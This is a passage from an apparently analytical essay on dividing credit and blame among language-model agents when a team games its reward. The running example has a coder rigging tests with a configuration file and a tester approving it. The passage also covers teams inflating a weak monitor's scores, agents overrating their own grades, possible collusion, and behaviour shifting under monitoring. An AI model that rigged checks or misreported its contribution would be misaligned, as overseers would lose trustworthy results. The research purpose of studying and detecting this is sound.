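*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) makes the same comparison for a team that falls short of the best it could have done. Blaming each agent for the improvement it could have made alone can assign more total blame than the shortfall, whereas Shapley blame always sums to the shortfall. If the best intended value this team could reach is 0.4, the shortfall is also 0.4. The coder and the tester could each have recovered all of it, so the one-at-a-time rule assigns 0.4 to each, or 0.8 in total, while the Shapley value assigns 0.2 to each.

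Calculating exact Shapley values requires a result for every possible set of agents. For n agents there are 2ⁿ sets, which means 8 for the planner, coder and tester, 512 for a team of nine, and more than a million for 20. Random sampling considerably reduces the number of results needed. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) divided responsibility among 20 separate actions by simulated agents and compared exact Shapley values with estimates from random samples. With a sample size of 1,000, the two sets of values usually had a cosine similarity above 0.99 (1 would mean that they were exactly proportional).

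Some methods with "Shapley" in their name use even less computation because they don't calculate the Shapley value. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) gives the full formula, then approximates it with leave-one-out credit, masking one worker at a time and checking whether the team still gets the right answer. On the gap in the running example, this would give the coder and tester 1 each instead of 0.5. The method also credits the planner with a fixed multiple, λ, of its workers' average positive credit. If the coder and tester each had a credit of 0.6 on the proxy, the planner would receive 0.6λ for an exploit to which it contributed nothing.

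Leave-one-out credit may still be good enough if the aim is only to find the agents worth looking at. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, tested several of these formulas on teams of four to six language-model agents. Leave-one-out credit identified the most important agents about as well as formulas that try many combinations, with between a half and a twelfth of the computation. However, they measured how important each agent was to doing the task well and did not study exploits.

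### Dividing the gap instead of the reward

These formulas divide whatever v they are given and contain no information about what the designers wanted. The results below are for the running example, with an honest agent as the reference policy throughout.

| Formula | What it divides | Planner | Coder | Tester | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Proxy reward | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
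| Leave-one-out | Intended value | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Leave-one-out | Gap | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley | Proxy reward | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Shapley | Intended value | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Shapley | Gap | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

COMA's figures for a coder that cheats half the time happen to equal the coder's Shapley values. Judged by the proxy reward, the coder and tester look like the team's two valuable members. Training the team with these numbers would stop rewarding the planner for something it did not do, but would also reward the exploit more precisely.

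The main argument for training with leave-one-out credit, given by Foerster and colleagues, is that any action that raises an agent's credit also raises the team's reward. This holds because the term after the minus sign doesn't depend on what the agent does. But the team's reward here is the proxy. When the coder adds its file, its credit and the team's proxy reward both rise by 0.6, but the program becomes useless.

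*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) relies on a similar argument. It uses Shapley values to divide a system's own evaluation score among its agents, and treats a negative share as the sign that an agent harms performance. It also argues that an agent does not benefit from sabotaging its teammates, because doing so shrinks the total to be divided. Both points hold as long as the score is right, but here the coder's share of the proxy is +0.3, so the method would not flag the coder, and rigging the tests makes the total larger.

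Dividing the gap fixes this without a new formula. Shapley values are linear, meaning that if one quantity is the difference between two others, an agent's share of it is the difference between its two shares. So

share of the gap = share of the proxy reward − share of the intended value.

For the coder, this is 0.3 − (−0.2) = 0.5. Leave-one-out credit and COMA's advantage have the same property, as long as both calculations use the same reference. A developer who already calculates credit on the proxy therefore only has to repeat the calculation on a better measure and subtract the result.

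The subtraction also splits the gap of 1 into two parts. The exploit earned the team 0.6 more proxy reward than honest work would have, and it lost 0.4 in work that an honest team would have delivered. The first figure is mainly what matters to an engineer measuring how much the exploit distorted training, while the second matters to a customer left without a working program. The coder and tester are equally involved in both parts here, but an agent's shares of the two can differ. For example, a third agent that threw away a working program after the tests had passed would have no share of the extra reward but a large share of the lost work.

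Some researchers already divide quantities other than reward. Tang and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the risk of an extreme event, such as a crash in a simulated market, so a high value means that an agent pushed the system towards the crash. Lu and colleagues calculated each agent's contribution to diagnostic accuracy and to ethical behaviour in a team of medical agents. An agent's contribution to one was often a poor guide to its contribution to the other, and some agents that raised accuracy lowered the ethics score. When Lu and colleagues changed the roles that did harm, the ethics score improved and accuracy held up. Accuracy was not a misspecified reward in that experiment, so it is only an analogy, but it shows that credit on one measure can conceal damage on another in real teams of language models.

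### The choice of reference policy

So far the reference policy has been an honest agent. Other choices are common and can change the answer completely. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an untrained coder doesn't know the trick and writes a working program 10% of the time, while an untrained tester misses the configuration file 80% of the time and otherwise sends it back. Leave-one-out credit is then as follows.

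| What takes the agent's place | Coder, proxy | Coder, gap | Tester, proxy | Tester, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An honest, competent agent | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| An untrained model | 0.9 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| Nothing, and files need approval to reach the tests | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing, and files go straight to the tests | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The coder's share of the gap is 1 in every row because none of the replacements would have cheated. Its credit on the proxy varies only with the replacement's programming ability, which is unrelated to the exploit. The tester's share of the gap ranges from 0 to 1, depending on what it is compared with. It is fully involved compared with an honest tester, but did only slightly worse than expected compared with an untrained model. If the tester is removed without a replacement, the result depends on a rule in the software that passes files between the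 agents.

Experiments confirm that the choice of replacement matters outside toy examples. In the simple games of *Collective eXplainable AI* (2021), an "absent" agent could stand still, move at random, or copy another player's action. The Shapley values for standing still and copying differed by an average of 73.1 reward units, while those for moving at random and copying differed by only 20.5. Agents that moved at random bumped into the edges of the map or destroyed the trees that the team was harvesting, so the comparison measured the replacement's damage as well as the agent's contribution.

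Lu and colleagues found something similar with language models. On a planning task set in Minecraft, they removed agents from some teams, and in others swapped the underlying model, GPT-5.4, for GPT-OSS-120B. They measured how evenly importance was spread over the agents, from 0 (all on one agent) to 1 (perfectly even). In teams with a central coordinator, removal gave 0.58 and swapping gave 0.93, because removing the coordinator can stop the team from working at all. In teams without a coordinator, removal gave the higher score, 0.71 compared with 0.47 for swapping. An investigator who relied on removal might therefore blame a coordinator for an exploit merely because the team can't work without one.

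They also tested a substitute that takes little compute, in which a language model reads about the team and estimates how well the team would do without a given agent. The estimates were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success where the team actually failed without the agent. Using a stronger model did not reliably help. Overestimating how well a team would do without an agent makes that agent's credit too small, so I would not rely on these estimates to decide who was responsible.

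The right reference depends on the question. Removing the tester shows whether the team needs one at all. Substituting a fixed weaker model is useful for comparing abilities. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) does this, using Llama3-8b-instruct to fill in for the missing parts of an agent across all 16 combinations of four parts. Substituting the model as it was before training shows what the training added. But if that model had already learned the exploit, as one model in Khalifa and colleagues' experiments had from examples of cheating, the coder's share of the gap would be 0. That figure would correctly describe the effect of this round of training but would be misleading about who rigged the tests.

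The natural reference for responsibility seems to be an honest agent of ordinary ability doing its assigned job. Triantafyllou and colleagues use a stricter standard, the best policy the agents could have followed. Under that standard, an honest coder who solves 40% of tasks when 70% was possible also receives blame, though only for a lack of skill. Tang and colleagues come closer to the ordinary standard by replacing risky actions with safe ones chosen by experts. Someone still has to decide what counts as safe or honest, and that decision largely determines how much responsibility a careless tester bears. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, points out that different reference actions define different quantities, so a credit score means little without its reference.

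### When can one calculate the gap?

Calculating the gap requires a measure of the intended objective, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that people's true preferences are expensive and noisy to collect. If the designer of the coding team could have measured usefulness cheaply and reliably, they would presumably have trained the agents on that measure, and there would be no gap to divide.

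An investigator has an easier task than the designer, however, because training needs a score for every attempt, often many thousands of them, whereas an investigation may concern a single exploit. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) trains coding models on one set of tests and keeps a better "gold" set out of training. A gold set like this, or a careful human reviewer, could supply the intended value for an investigation even if either was too slow or costly to use in training.

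But the formulas also require the intended value for teams that never existed, such as this team with an honest tester. If a person has to judge 20 runs of each version of the team, leave-one-out credit for three agents takes 80 judgements and the Shapley value takes 160. For nine agents, the figures are 200 and 10,240. Leave-one-out credit is therefore much easier to justify with human reviewers than with automatic tests, even though its credits don't sum to the team's total.

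Errors in the measure carry over into the shares, and some are much worse than others. If the strict check wrongly fails one working program in ten, the error has only a small effect. An honest team's measured value falls from 0.4 to 0.36, so it appears to have a gap of 0.04, and the coder's leave-one-out share of the exploit drops from 1 to 0.96. But if the strict check also runs through pytest and loads the coder's configuration file, the useless program gets full marks on both measures. The gap is then 0, and so is every agent's share of it under all three formulas. Because the formulas can only divide a gap that the check reveals, the check's independence from the exploit matters more than its accuracy on ordinary programs.

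An accidental bug that the tests miss also produces a gap. If the reference coder would have avoided the bug, the coder that introduced it would get the same share as one that cheated. One should therefore confirm the exploit before dividing the gap.

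## Does the way reward is divided change how much a team exploits it?

An investigator can use these formulas after an exploit, but researchers designed most of them for training. Training a team on individual credit changes what each agent learns, so it might also change how much the team exploits its reward. Only one experiment, a small 2026 student project by Park, seems to test this directly.

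### Three ways to divide a monitor's score

The three agents in Park's teams were copies of Llama-3.1-8B, each with its own small set of trainable parameters. They discussed a programming task for up to eight turns, in a channel their instructions described as private, until one of them submitted code. The monitor, a weaker model called Llama-3.2-3B, scored each attempt between 0 and 1 without seeing the tests. Its score was the proxy reward, and the test results represented the intended objective.

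Park compared three rules for dividing the monitor's score:

- With a shared reward, every agent receives the full score.
- With counterfactual credit, Park's program redraws one agent's contribution, keeps the other agents' messages, and asks the monitor for a new score. The agent receives the original score minus the new one. (Park calls this rule COMA, although it uses a fresh sample instead of a critic.)
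- With individual grades, the monitor also grades each agent separately, and each agent receives its own grade.

Park also trained a single agent on the full score. Park trained each version five times with different random seeds, for 240 steps per run on 200 tasks, and then tested it on 50 new tasks. The results on the new tasks are averages over the five runs, with standard errors.

| Division rule | Share of tasks passed | Monitor's score | Gap |
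|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual credit | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.63 ± 0.03 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |
| Shared reward | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.75 ± 0.02 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Individual grades | 0.48 ± 0.03 | 0.73 ± 0.01 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |
| Single agent | 0.42 ± 0.11 | 0.58 ± 0.12 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |

The gap was 0.22 smaller with counterfactual credit than with either the shared reward or individual grades. That difference is about 2.6 standard errors for the shared reward and four for individual grades, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only five runs. Slightly more than half of the difference from the shared reward comes from a lower monitor score, and the rest comes from a higher pass rate. The difference from the single agent is much less clear, at about 1.4 standard errors.

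Two of Park's broader claims have less support. Park concludes that individual grades widen the gap, but they produced the same gap as the shared reward, with less variation between runs. Park also says that the effect grows with training, but the difference between individual grades and counterfactual credit hardly changed between steps 120 and 240, from 0.21 to 0.22. The gap shrank under both rules, from 0.31 to 0.25 with individual grades and from 0.10 to 0.03 with counterfactual credit.

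### What the monitor paid for

When the monitor made a mistake, it nearly always scored a failing program too high. Of 1,000 evaluations, 40.5% gave a failing program 0.5 or more, and only 1.3% gave a correct program less than 0.5. Since about half of the programs failed, roughly four in five failing programs received at least 0.5. The average score was 0.61 for failing code and 0.73 for correct code.

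The monitor gave 0.8 to a program that failed every test, praising the team for understanding the mathematics and improving the code through discussion. It also gave 0.8 to a function that missed overlapping matches when counting how often one string occurs in another, and 0.9 to a malformed one-line program.

The counting function looks like an ordinary mistake, though, rather than an attempt to fool anyone. Park's gap measures how much the monitor over-rewarded the team, which is broader than the confirmed exploits that Hu and colleagues counted. Even an honest team would have a gap with this monitor, and the gap would grow with the number of tasks the team failed. If the monitor gave every team the average scores above, a team that passed 60% of tasks would have a gap of about 0.08, and one that passed 50% would have a gap of about 0.17. So about 0.09 of the 0.22 difference between counterfactual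 credit and the shared reward could arise even if the teams tried equally hard to please the monitor.

Park also tested for free-riding by replacing one trained agent with the untrained model and measuring the change in the monitor's score. In the three-agent teams the change was never more than 0.03, and Park concludes that there was little free-riding. The result suggests that no team depended on any one trained agent. But replacing a free-riding agent would also leave the score unchanged, so the test cannot rule out free-riding.

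In a further test, a simple classifier used only the words in the conversation to tell episodes with a large gap from those with a small one. It was right 67% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Park calls this a test for collusion, but the classifier did best on the single agent, which had nobody to collude with. It seems more likely that the monitor rates certain ways of writing highly, whoever uses them.

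### Better credit or weaker training?

Park's explanation is that counterfactual credit ties each agent's reward to its real effect. But counterfactual credit measures that effect by the monitor's score. Turning a failing program into a correct one raises the score by about 0.12 on average. Making a failing program look better without fixing it might raise the score from 0.61, the average for failing programs, to 0.9, a gain of 0.29. Counterfactual credit would then give more than twice as much reward for the second change, just as it gave the coder 0.6 for rigging the tests in the running example.

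There is also a theoretical reason to doubt the explanation. As with COMA's baseline, subtracting a score that doesn't depend on the agent's action leaves the average direction of training unchanged, which Li and colleagues prove for leave-one-out credit too. On average, then, counterfactual credit and the shared reward should both train agents to raise the monitor's score. (Park's rule does not quite meet the condition, because later messages that it keeps unchanged may respond to the agent's original message.)

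The small gap could instead mean that counterfactual credit was less effective at training the agents to raise the monitor's score. Suppose the monitor scores an attempt at 0.70, then at 0.65 after one agent's contribution is redrawn. That agent's credit is 0.05, compared with 0.70 under the shared reward. A smaller signal is not always a problem, because many training programs rescale their updates. But both scores are noisy, and when they are this close, noise can easily determine which is larger.

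Park's description of the training suggests a more serious problem. The program first calculates an advantage for the whole team by comparing the attempt's score with the average of four attempts at the task. Park writes that it then multiplies this advantage by each agent's credit. Suppose an attempt scores 0.4 when the average is 0.7, so the advantage is negative, and redrawing one agent's contribution would have given 0.6, so that agent's credit is −0.2. The product is positive, so training would make the agent more likely to repeat a message that lowered the score. If the program really works this way, counterfactual credit did not consistently train agents to score well with the monitor, and the gap could have stayed small for that reason alone.

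The results are mixed. With counterfactual credit, the pass rate on new tasks stayed at 0.60 in the second half of training while the monitor's score fell from about 0.70 to 0.63, which narrowed the gap between them. That fall is odd because the agents' only reward came from the monitor. The explanation cannot simply be that training had no effect, because the agents' pass rate on the training tasks rose by 0.13, almost as much as the 0.15 with the shared reward.

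Park does not report how an untrained team performs on the same 50 tasks, which would help settle the question. If such a team also passed about 60% of them with a gap near 0, then the other rules made the agents worse and counterfactual credit only avoided that harm. If its gap was already 0.25, counterfactual credit removed an existing problem. The closest available evidence is the free-rider test on the single agent, which replaces the only agent with an untrained one. According to the key to Park's table, the monitor's score was 0.16 higher after the replacement, which would mean that training had made the single agent worse even at getting a high score from the monitor. This evidence is weak because the signs in the table do not match Park's description in the text.

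Weaker training therefore seems at least as likely an explanation as better credit. One could test this by training a team on the shared reward with smaller updates, or by stopping each team when it reached the same monitor score. Park suggests another experiment, planting an agent that deliberately misleads the monitor and checking whether each rule contains its influence. Another reason for caution is that the project's agents seemed to behave differently at step 120 when told they were being monitored, but the difference did not hold up at step 240 with more seeds.

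### Other teams trained with individual credit

Several larger projects also train language-model teams with individual credit, but they measure accuracy, not exploits. Li and colleagues propose CCPO, a leave-one-out method, and SEPO, in which agents grade themselves and each other. *Who Deserves the Reward?* introduces SHARP, which hides one worker's output at a time. *COSAC* (2026) trains four small models that answer a question in turn, each reading the earlier answers. It estimates each model's credit by grouping that model's outputs according to the option the model chose.

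| Method | Test | Baseline | With individual credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCPO | MATH500, four models | 60.0, 51.8, 75.4, 78.0% | 61.0, 53.4, 77.6, 79.4% |
| SEPO | MATH500, three teams | 57.8, 87.0, 87.2% | 59.2, 87.0, 87.4% |
| SHARP | Average of four question-answering benchmarks | 30.81 | 32.56 |
| COSAC | Reward for correct agreement on ten science questions | 0.838 ± 0.043 | 0.910 ± 0.039 |

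CCPO, SEPO and SHARP were compared with a shared reward, and COSAC with a method called MA-GRPO. These gains are modest. Across all the mathematics benchmarks in the same experiment, CCPO beat the shared reward in 13 of 18 comparisons. On one small benchmark, AMC23, it gained 15 points with one model and lost 12.5 with another. Li and colleagues ran each experiment only once and warn against reading much into small differences. CCPO also used more computation than training with the shared reward.

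*Who Deserves the Reward?* reports larger improvements for SHARP, of 23.66% over single agents and 14.05% over other teams. These figures compare SHARP with the average of several baselines, some of them untrained. Its lead over the best baseline, a team trained on a shared reward, is 1.75 points, or about 6%. On one benchmark, accuracy rose from 47.00% to 47.60% when only the planner received credit, to 48.00% when only the workers did, and to 50.76% when both did. Calculating credit for every worker nearly doubled the time per training round, from 684 to 1,345 seconds.

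SHARP does not remove the shared reward. An agent's total reward is

0.9 × team accuracy + 0.9 × individual credit + 0.1 × a score for valid tool use.

A worker that contributes nothing to a correct answer therefore still receives 0.9 from the first term. This matters in practice because, after training, about 13% of workers had positive credit and 4.4% had negative credit. For the other 83%, hiding the worker's output made no difference to whether the team was right. If such a team exploited its reward, SHARP would give the agents behind the exploit more reward than the agents that played no part in it, but it would reward both.

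In these studies, the reward depended mainly on whether an answer matched the correct one. Because this proxy was close to the intended objective, the agents had little to exploit. We therefore can't infer from a gain in accuracy how the same method would behave with a monitor like Park's.

Even an answer key can be wrong, and an example in *Who Deserves the Reward?* shows how this affects credit. The team had to say which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker found that the governor was Thomas Jefferson and that formal parties did not yet exist, and the team answered accordingly. When the worker's findings were hidden, the team instead placed Jefferson in the Democratic-Republican tradition. The paper presents this worker as harmful, meaning by its definition that the team was marked right without the worker and wrong with it. Training on this credit would teach the worker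 not to give the correct information it had found.

*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* has no experiments, but its design deserves attention because it handles successes and failures differently. After a failure, it looks for the first harmful message and trains the agent to prefer a better one, while still allowing credit for later attempts at repair. After a success, it divides the score by Shapley value and then divides each agent's share among its messages:

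credit for a message = φ × [1/k + λ × (s − average s)].

Here φ is the agent's Shapley value, k is the number of messages it wrote, and λ is a constant of at most 1/2. A judge, which may be a language model, sets s to 1 if the message advanced the agent's overall contribution, −1 if it worked against that contribution, and 0 otherwise.

An exploit looks like a success, so the method would reward the messages that contributed to it. Suppose the coder's Shapley value is 0.3, as in the running example, and it wrote three messages. The judge gives 1 to the message that added the configuration file and 0 to the other two. With λ at 1/2, the message with the file receives 0.2 and each of the others 0.05. The method would thus identify the message behind the exploit quite accurately and then train the coder to write more like it. It would look for a harmful message only if a stricter check counted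 the exploit as a failure.

### Grades from the agents themselves

SEPO avoids the extra runs that counterfactual credit needs by asking the agents who contributed what. After each attempt, both agents choose a grade for their own work and one for their partner's. The program combines each agent's grade for itself with its partner's grade for it, and turns the results into two shares that add up to 1. In the version that compares attempts, an agent's bonus is its share minus its average share over several attempts at the same problem. A separate checker decides whether the final answer is right, and the agent receives

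1 + 0.2 × bonus if it is right, and −1 − 0.2 × bonus if it is wrong.

A larger share brings more credit for a success and more blame for a failure. If the chance of success is p, increasing the bonus by b changes the expected reward by

0.2 × b × (2p − 1).

Claiming too much therefore raises an agent's expected reward whenever success is more likely than failure. The gain is largest for an agent that has rigged the checker, because that agent can be almost certain of success.

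The grades give each agent a score to exploit besides the team's. An agent can raise its share without doing better work by praising itself or giving its partner a low grade. It could also write messages that impress its partner, much as Park's teams may have impressed the monitor. In a larger team, two agents could praise each other at the expense of a third. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such grades can be "noisy or exploitable" and recommend reliable external checks.

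Their formula limits the damage. The bonus stays between −1 and 1, so a right answer earns at least 0.8 and a wrong one at most −0.8. If the checker is sound, no grade can make a wrong answer earn more reward than a right one. An agent that always gives itself top marks also gains nothing in the long run, because its average share rises until the bonus disappears. By then, though, its grades for itself are no longer evidence of who did the work.

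Without such limits, the problem can be severe. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained single models, not teams, that graded their own answers. In one condition the grade was the reward, and in another the models still graded themselves but were rewarded for the answer's true quality. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote summaries and its grade was the reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while measured quality stayed near 0.05. A model trained without self-grading reached a measured quality of about 0.20.

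Some of this overrating occurred even without the incentive. On summaries, self-grades exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not. The measure of quality was word overlap with a reference summary, and even a good summary can score low on that, so the 0.55 may partly reflect a harsh standard. The difference of 0.37 is a better estimate of how much the incentive added. Overrating was much smaller on judging whether film reviews were positive, a task with clear answers. There it was about 0.20 even when the grade was the reward.

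Mistral-7B, the other model that Africa and Ting tested, still got 75% of simple arithmetic problems right while inflating its grades. So an agent may do good work and still overstate its contribution, and an investigator who relied on its grades could blame the wrong teammate.

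## Which agents caused the exploit, and how should blame be divided?

The formulas for individual credit measure how much an agent changed a result, but an investigator explaining a single exploit may first want to know simply which agents caused it. Lawyers commonly use the but-for test, under which an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. In the running example, both this test and the one Porter and colleagues used pick out the coder and the tester but not the planner.

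### Two coders who both cheat

Suppose the team has two coders instead of one, and each adds its own rigged configuration file. The tester approves both. Either file alone is enough to produce a pass, so removing just one would not change the result. Neither coder is therefore a but-for cause, and each one's leave-one-out share of the gap is 0. Only the tester is left to blame. This can't be right, since it excuses each coder because the other also cheated.

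Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a definition that he and Judea Pearl developed, which can handle such cases. It describes an episode with structural equations, which state how each event depends on earlier ones. Here one equation is enough:

pass = approval × max(file A, file B),

where each term is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. In this episode every term is 1, and changing file A to 0 leaves the result at 1. But an investigator may repeat the but-for test under a contingency, which means with some other part of the episode altered. Under the contingency that coder B added no file, changing file A from 1 to 0 also changes the result from 1 to 0. Coder A's file is therefore a cause, and so is coder B's.

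Contingencies need limits, or too many actions would count as causes. A revised version of the definition, from 2015, allows an investigator to hold other actions only at what they actually were. A set of actions is then a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

- The actions and the outcome both happened.
- Changing the actions, with some of the other actions held as they actually were, would have prevented the outcome.
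- No smaller part of the set meets the other two conditions.

Neither file is now a cause by itself, because the other would still be there if it were removed. The two files together are a cause, and each coder supplied one of them. Both coders also meet the test that Porter and colleagues take from legal theory. For example, coder A's file and the tester's approval are together enough for a pass, but the approval alone would not be.

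These definitions only separate causes from everything else. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, added a degree of responsibility, which is

1 / (1 + k),

where k is the smallest number of other actions that would have to change before the outcome depended on this agent. For coder A, one other action would have to change (coder B's), so its degree is 1/2. Coder B's degree is also 1/2. The tester could have prevented the exploit without any other change, so its degree is 1. Chockler and Halpern's example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes was decisive and each of those voters has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure roughly matches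 how people assign responsibility.

One weakness of the degree is that it depends only on the smallest set of changes. Suppose coder A's file works alone, while coders B and C build another bypass that works only if both do their part. Preventing the exploit would take a change by coder A and a change by either B or C, so all three have a degree of 1/2, even though coder A's change is needed either way. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) makes this criticism with a similar example and uses the Shapley value instead. With the tester's behaviour held fixed, that gives coder A 2/3 of the gap and the other two coders 1/6 each. The degree has the advantage that one can compare it across teams, whereas a Shapley share only compares an agent with its teammates.

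Neither number reflects what an agent knew. Chockler and Halpern use the word "blame" for a separate quantity, the degree of responsibility that an agent could expect to bear given what it knew. Chockler gives the example of ten marksmen who all fire at someone, when only one has live bullets and none of them knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, suppose the tester approves files without opening them, and knows only that 5% of such files are rigged. Its responsibility for this exploit is 1 but its blame is 0.05. If it opened the file and understood it, its blame is 1. (Blame here is just a number, so calculating it for an AI agent doesn't contradict Porter and colleagues, who deny that such agents can be morally to blame.)

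### Agents that would have cheated another way

The but-for test also has trouble with a coder that has a backup plan. Suppose a single coder adds the file to its first draft. Before submitting, it always checks for the file and adds one if none is there, so leaving the file out of the first draft would have made no difference.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, study cases like this, in which agents act one after another and respond to what they see. In their example, an assassin poisons a glass of water, but would have poisoned it later if it had not already contained poison. If we apply the but-for test to sets of actions, the cause of the exploit is adding the file to the first draft together with not adding one before submission, even though the second action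 was harmless. The 2015 definition does better because it lets us hold that action fixed. If the file had been left out of the first draft and nothing had been added later, there would have been no exploit, so adding the file to the first draft is a cause by itself.

But holding actions fixed creates a problem when one agent adapts to another. Suppose the tester has time to inspect either the configuration files or the test files, and the coder can see which it chooses. The tester inspects the test files, so the coder rigs a configuration file. If one holds the coder's trick fixed, the tester would have caught it by inspecting the configuration files, and the 2015 definition therefore counts the tester's choice as a cause. In reality, the coder would have switched to rigging the test files. The tester could not have prevented the exploit by choosing differently, and it seems wrong to call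 its choice a cause. (In the original example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the water, and the assassin sees this and poisons the wine.)

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that handles both cases. It starts from a smallest set of actions such that changing all of them would have prevented the outcome. An action in this set counts as part of the cause only if the agent would still have had the same information when it took the action. Otherwise, the action is only a contingency. For the coder with a backup plan, the cause is the file in the first draft. For the adaptive coder, the cause is the trick it chose and does not include the tester's choice.

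The backup plan also exposes a flaw in the degree of responsibility. A coder that would have cheated only once has a degree of 1, but a backup plan lowers it to 1/2, because one more action has to change before the exploit fails. A coder that is more determined to cheat is therefore held less responsible, much as COMA's formula assigns less blame for a firm habit. Triantafyllou and colleagues fix this by not counting an agent's own contingencies, which restores the degree to 1. They also average over all the causes of an outcome instead of using only one.

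To find out how much the choice of definition matters, they simulated Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid cards for a series of prizes. In their version, a team of two agents plays against two opponents, and all four follow simple rules. For each hand size from four to eight cards, they took 50 games that the team failed to win and searched for the moves that caused the failure. With six cards each, the two agents make 12 moves in a game. In at least half of the six-card games, the causes found under the 2015 definition included two or more moves for which the agent would have had different information. Under the but-for test, they included three or more such moves. Most of the games had at least 13 causes under the 2015 definition, and in most of them at least four causes included unnecessary actions, as in the case of the adaptive coder.

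Correcting these errors changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a total of at most 50% to 112%, depending on the formula. The total can exceed 100% because it adds the changes for both agents. These figures are the largest changes in any game, so a typical change may have been much smaller. Chockler and Halpern's degree was the most sensitive to moves made with different information, but removing the causes with unnecessary actions changed it in only one of the 250 games.

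This definition would be hard to apply to a team of language models. The calculation assumes that the investigator knows every agent's policy and every random event in the episode. Triantafyllou and colleagues also tried every alternative move and limited the search to causes of at most four actions. Trying every move is feasible with a hand of eight cards, but not when each move is a message of several hundred words.

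### A hint from the planner

So far, the planner has not contributed to the exploit. Suppose its plan now contains a hint, such as a remark that only the test report matters. The coder cheats with probability 0.9 if it reads the hint and 0.1 if it does not, and the tester approves everything. On average, the hint increases the gap by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. All of this effect passes through the coder, because the hint can't change the test report unless the coder acts on it.

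The total counterfactual effect suits an episode in which the coder is known to have cheated better than the average does. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the expected result if an action had been different but chance had played the same part, minus the actual result. Since nobody can observe the same episode both with and without the hint, the calculation needs an assumption about chance. The paper's assumption implies here that a coder which would have cheated without the hint would also have cheated with it. Out of 100 episodes with the hint, the coder then cheats in 90, and in 10 of those it would have cheated anyway. Removing the hint from an episode in which the coder cheated therefore lowers the expected gap from 1 to 1/9, a reduction of about 0.89. Without the assumption, the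 reduction could be anywhere from 0.89 to 1, and running the team more times would not by itself narrow the range.

They then split the effect according to how it reached the outcome:

total effect = effect through agents − reverse effect through the environment.

To calculate the effect through agents, one keeps the original action but has every later agent act as it would have after the alternative. The reverse effect is what would change if one then undid the alternative's influence on the environment while the agents kept their new actions. For the hint, the effect through agents is the whole 0.89 and the reverse effect is 0. The Shapley value divides the effect through agents among the later agents. Here the coder gets all of it, and a tester that approves everything gets none.

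Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the method on simulated treatment for sepsis, in which a clinician can override an AI system's recommendations. In one case the treatment failed, but would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10. About 45.6% of this effect passed through the later actions of the clinician and the AI, and 54.4% through the patient's condition. The researchers suggest that a clinician who had never worked with this AI could be expected to foresee the effect on the patient, but not how the AI would respond. The clinician would bear 73.5% of the blame if the part of the effect that passed through the AI were left out.

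By the same reasoning, a planner that had never worked with the coder would bear no blame for a hint it gave, because the hint affects the outcome only through the coder. That may be fair for a careless remark, but it would be much too lenient for an explicit instruction to rig the tests, since whoever gives an instruction can expect the recipient to follow it.

The agents' shares can also be misread. In another experiment, a language model directed two agents that carried objects around a grid. When Triantafyllou and colleagues made one carrier pick up a different object, the language model changed its delivery instruction. Its share of the effect was still 0, because its instructions don't move anything by themselves, and the carrier that followed them had the whole share. An investigator who looked only at these shares would clear any agent that acts by giving instructions. The planner's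 responsibility for the hint is better measured by the total effect of 0.89, since the shares only describe how that effect passed through the agents.

The shares are also a poor measure of blame for agents that fail to intervene. In the sepsis simulations, the clinician's share fell to zero when the clinician trusted the AI completely and never overrode it. For the same reason, a tester that approves everything has no share in the effect of the hint, although it could have stopped the exploit.

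### Agents that could have stopped the exploit

If a planner read about the coder's file and said nothing, a causal model can include its silence by treating "report" and "don't report" as two possible actions. The silence is a but-for cause if a report would have led the engineer to cancel the reward. But the same reasoning applies to every agent that could have intervened, however unlikely its intervention was to succeed.

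Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, account for the chance that a different action would have prevented the harm. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow, neither brakes, and they crash. If car 1 had braked, it would still have failed to stop with probability 0.2. For car 2, that probability is 0.6.

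| Cars that brake | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| Only car 1 | 0.2 |
| Only car 2 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.12 |

Mu and Najib use the Shapley value, and assume that the agents outside a given set do everything they can to prevent the outcome. The responsibility of each car is

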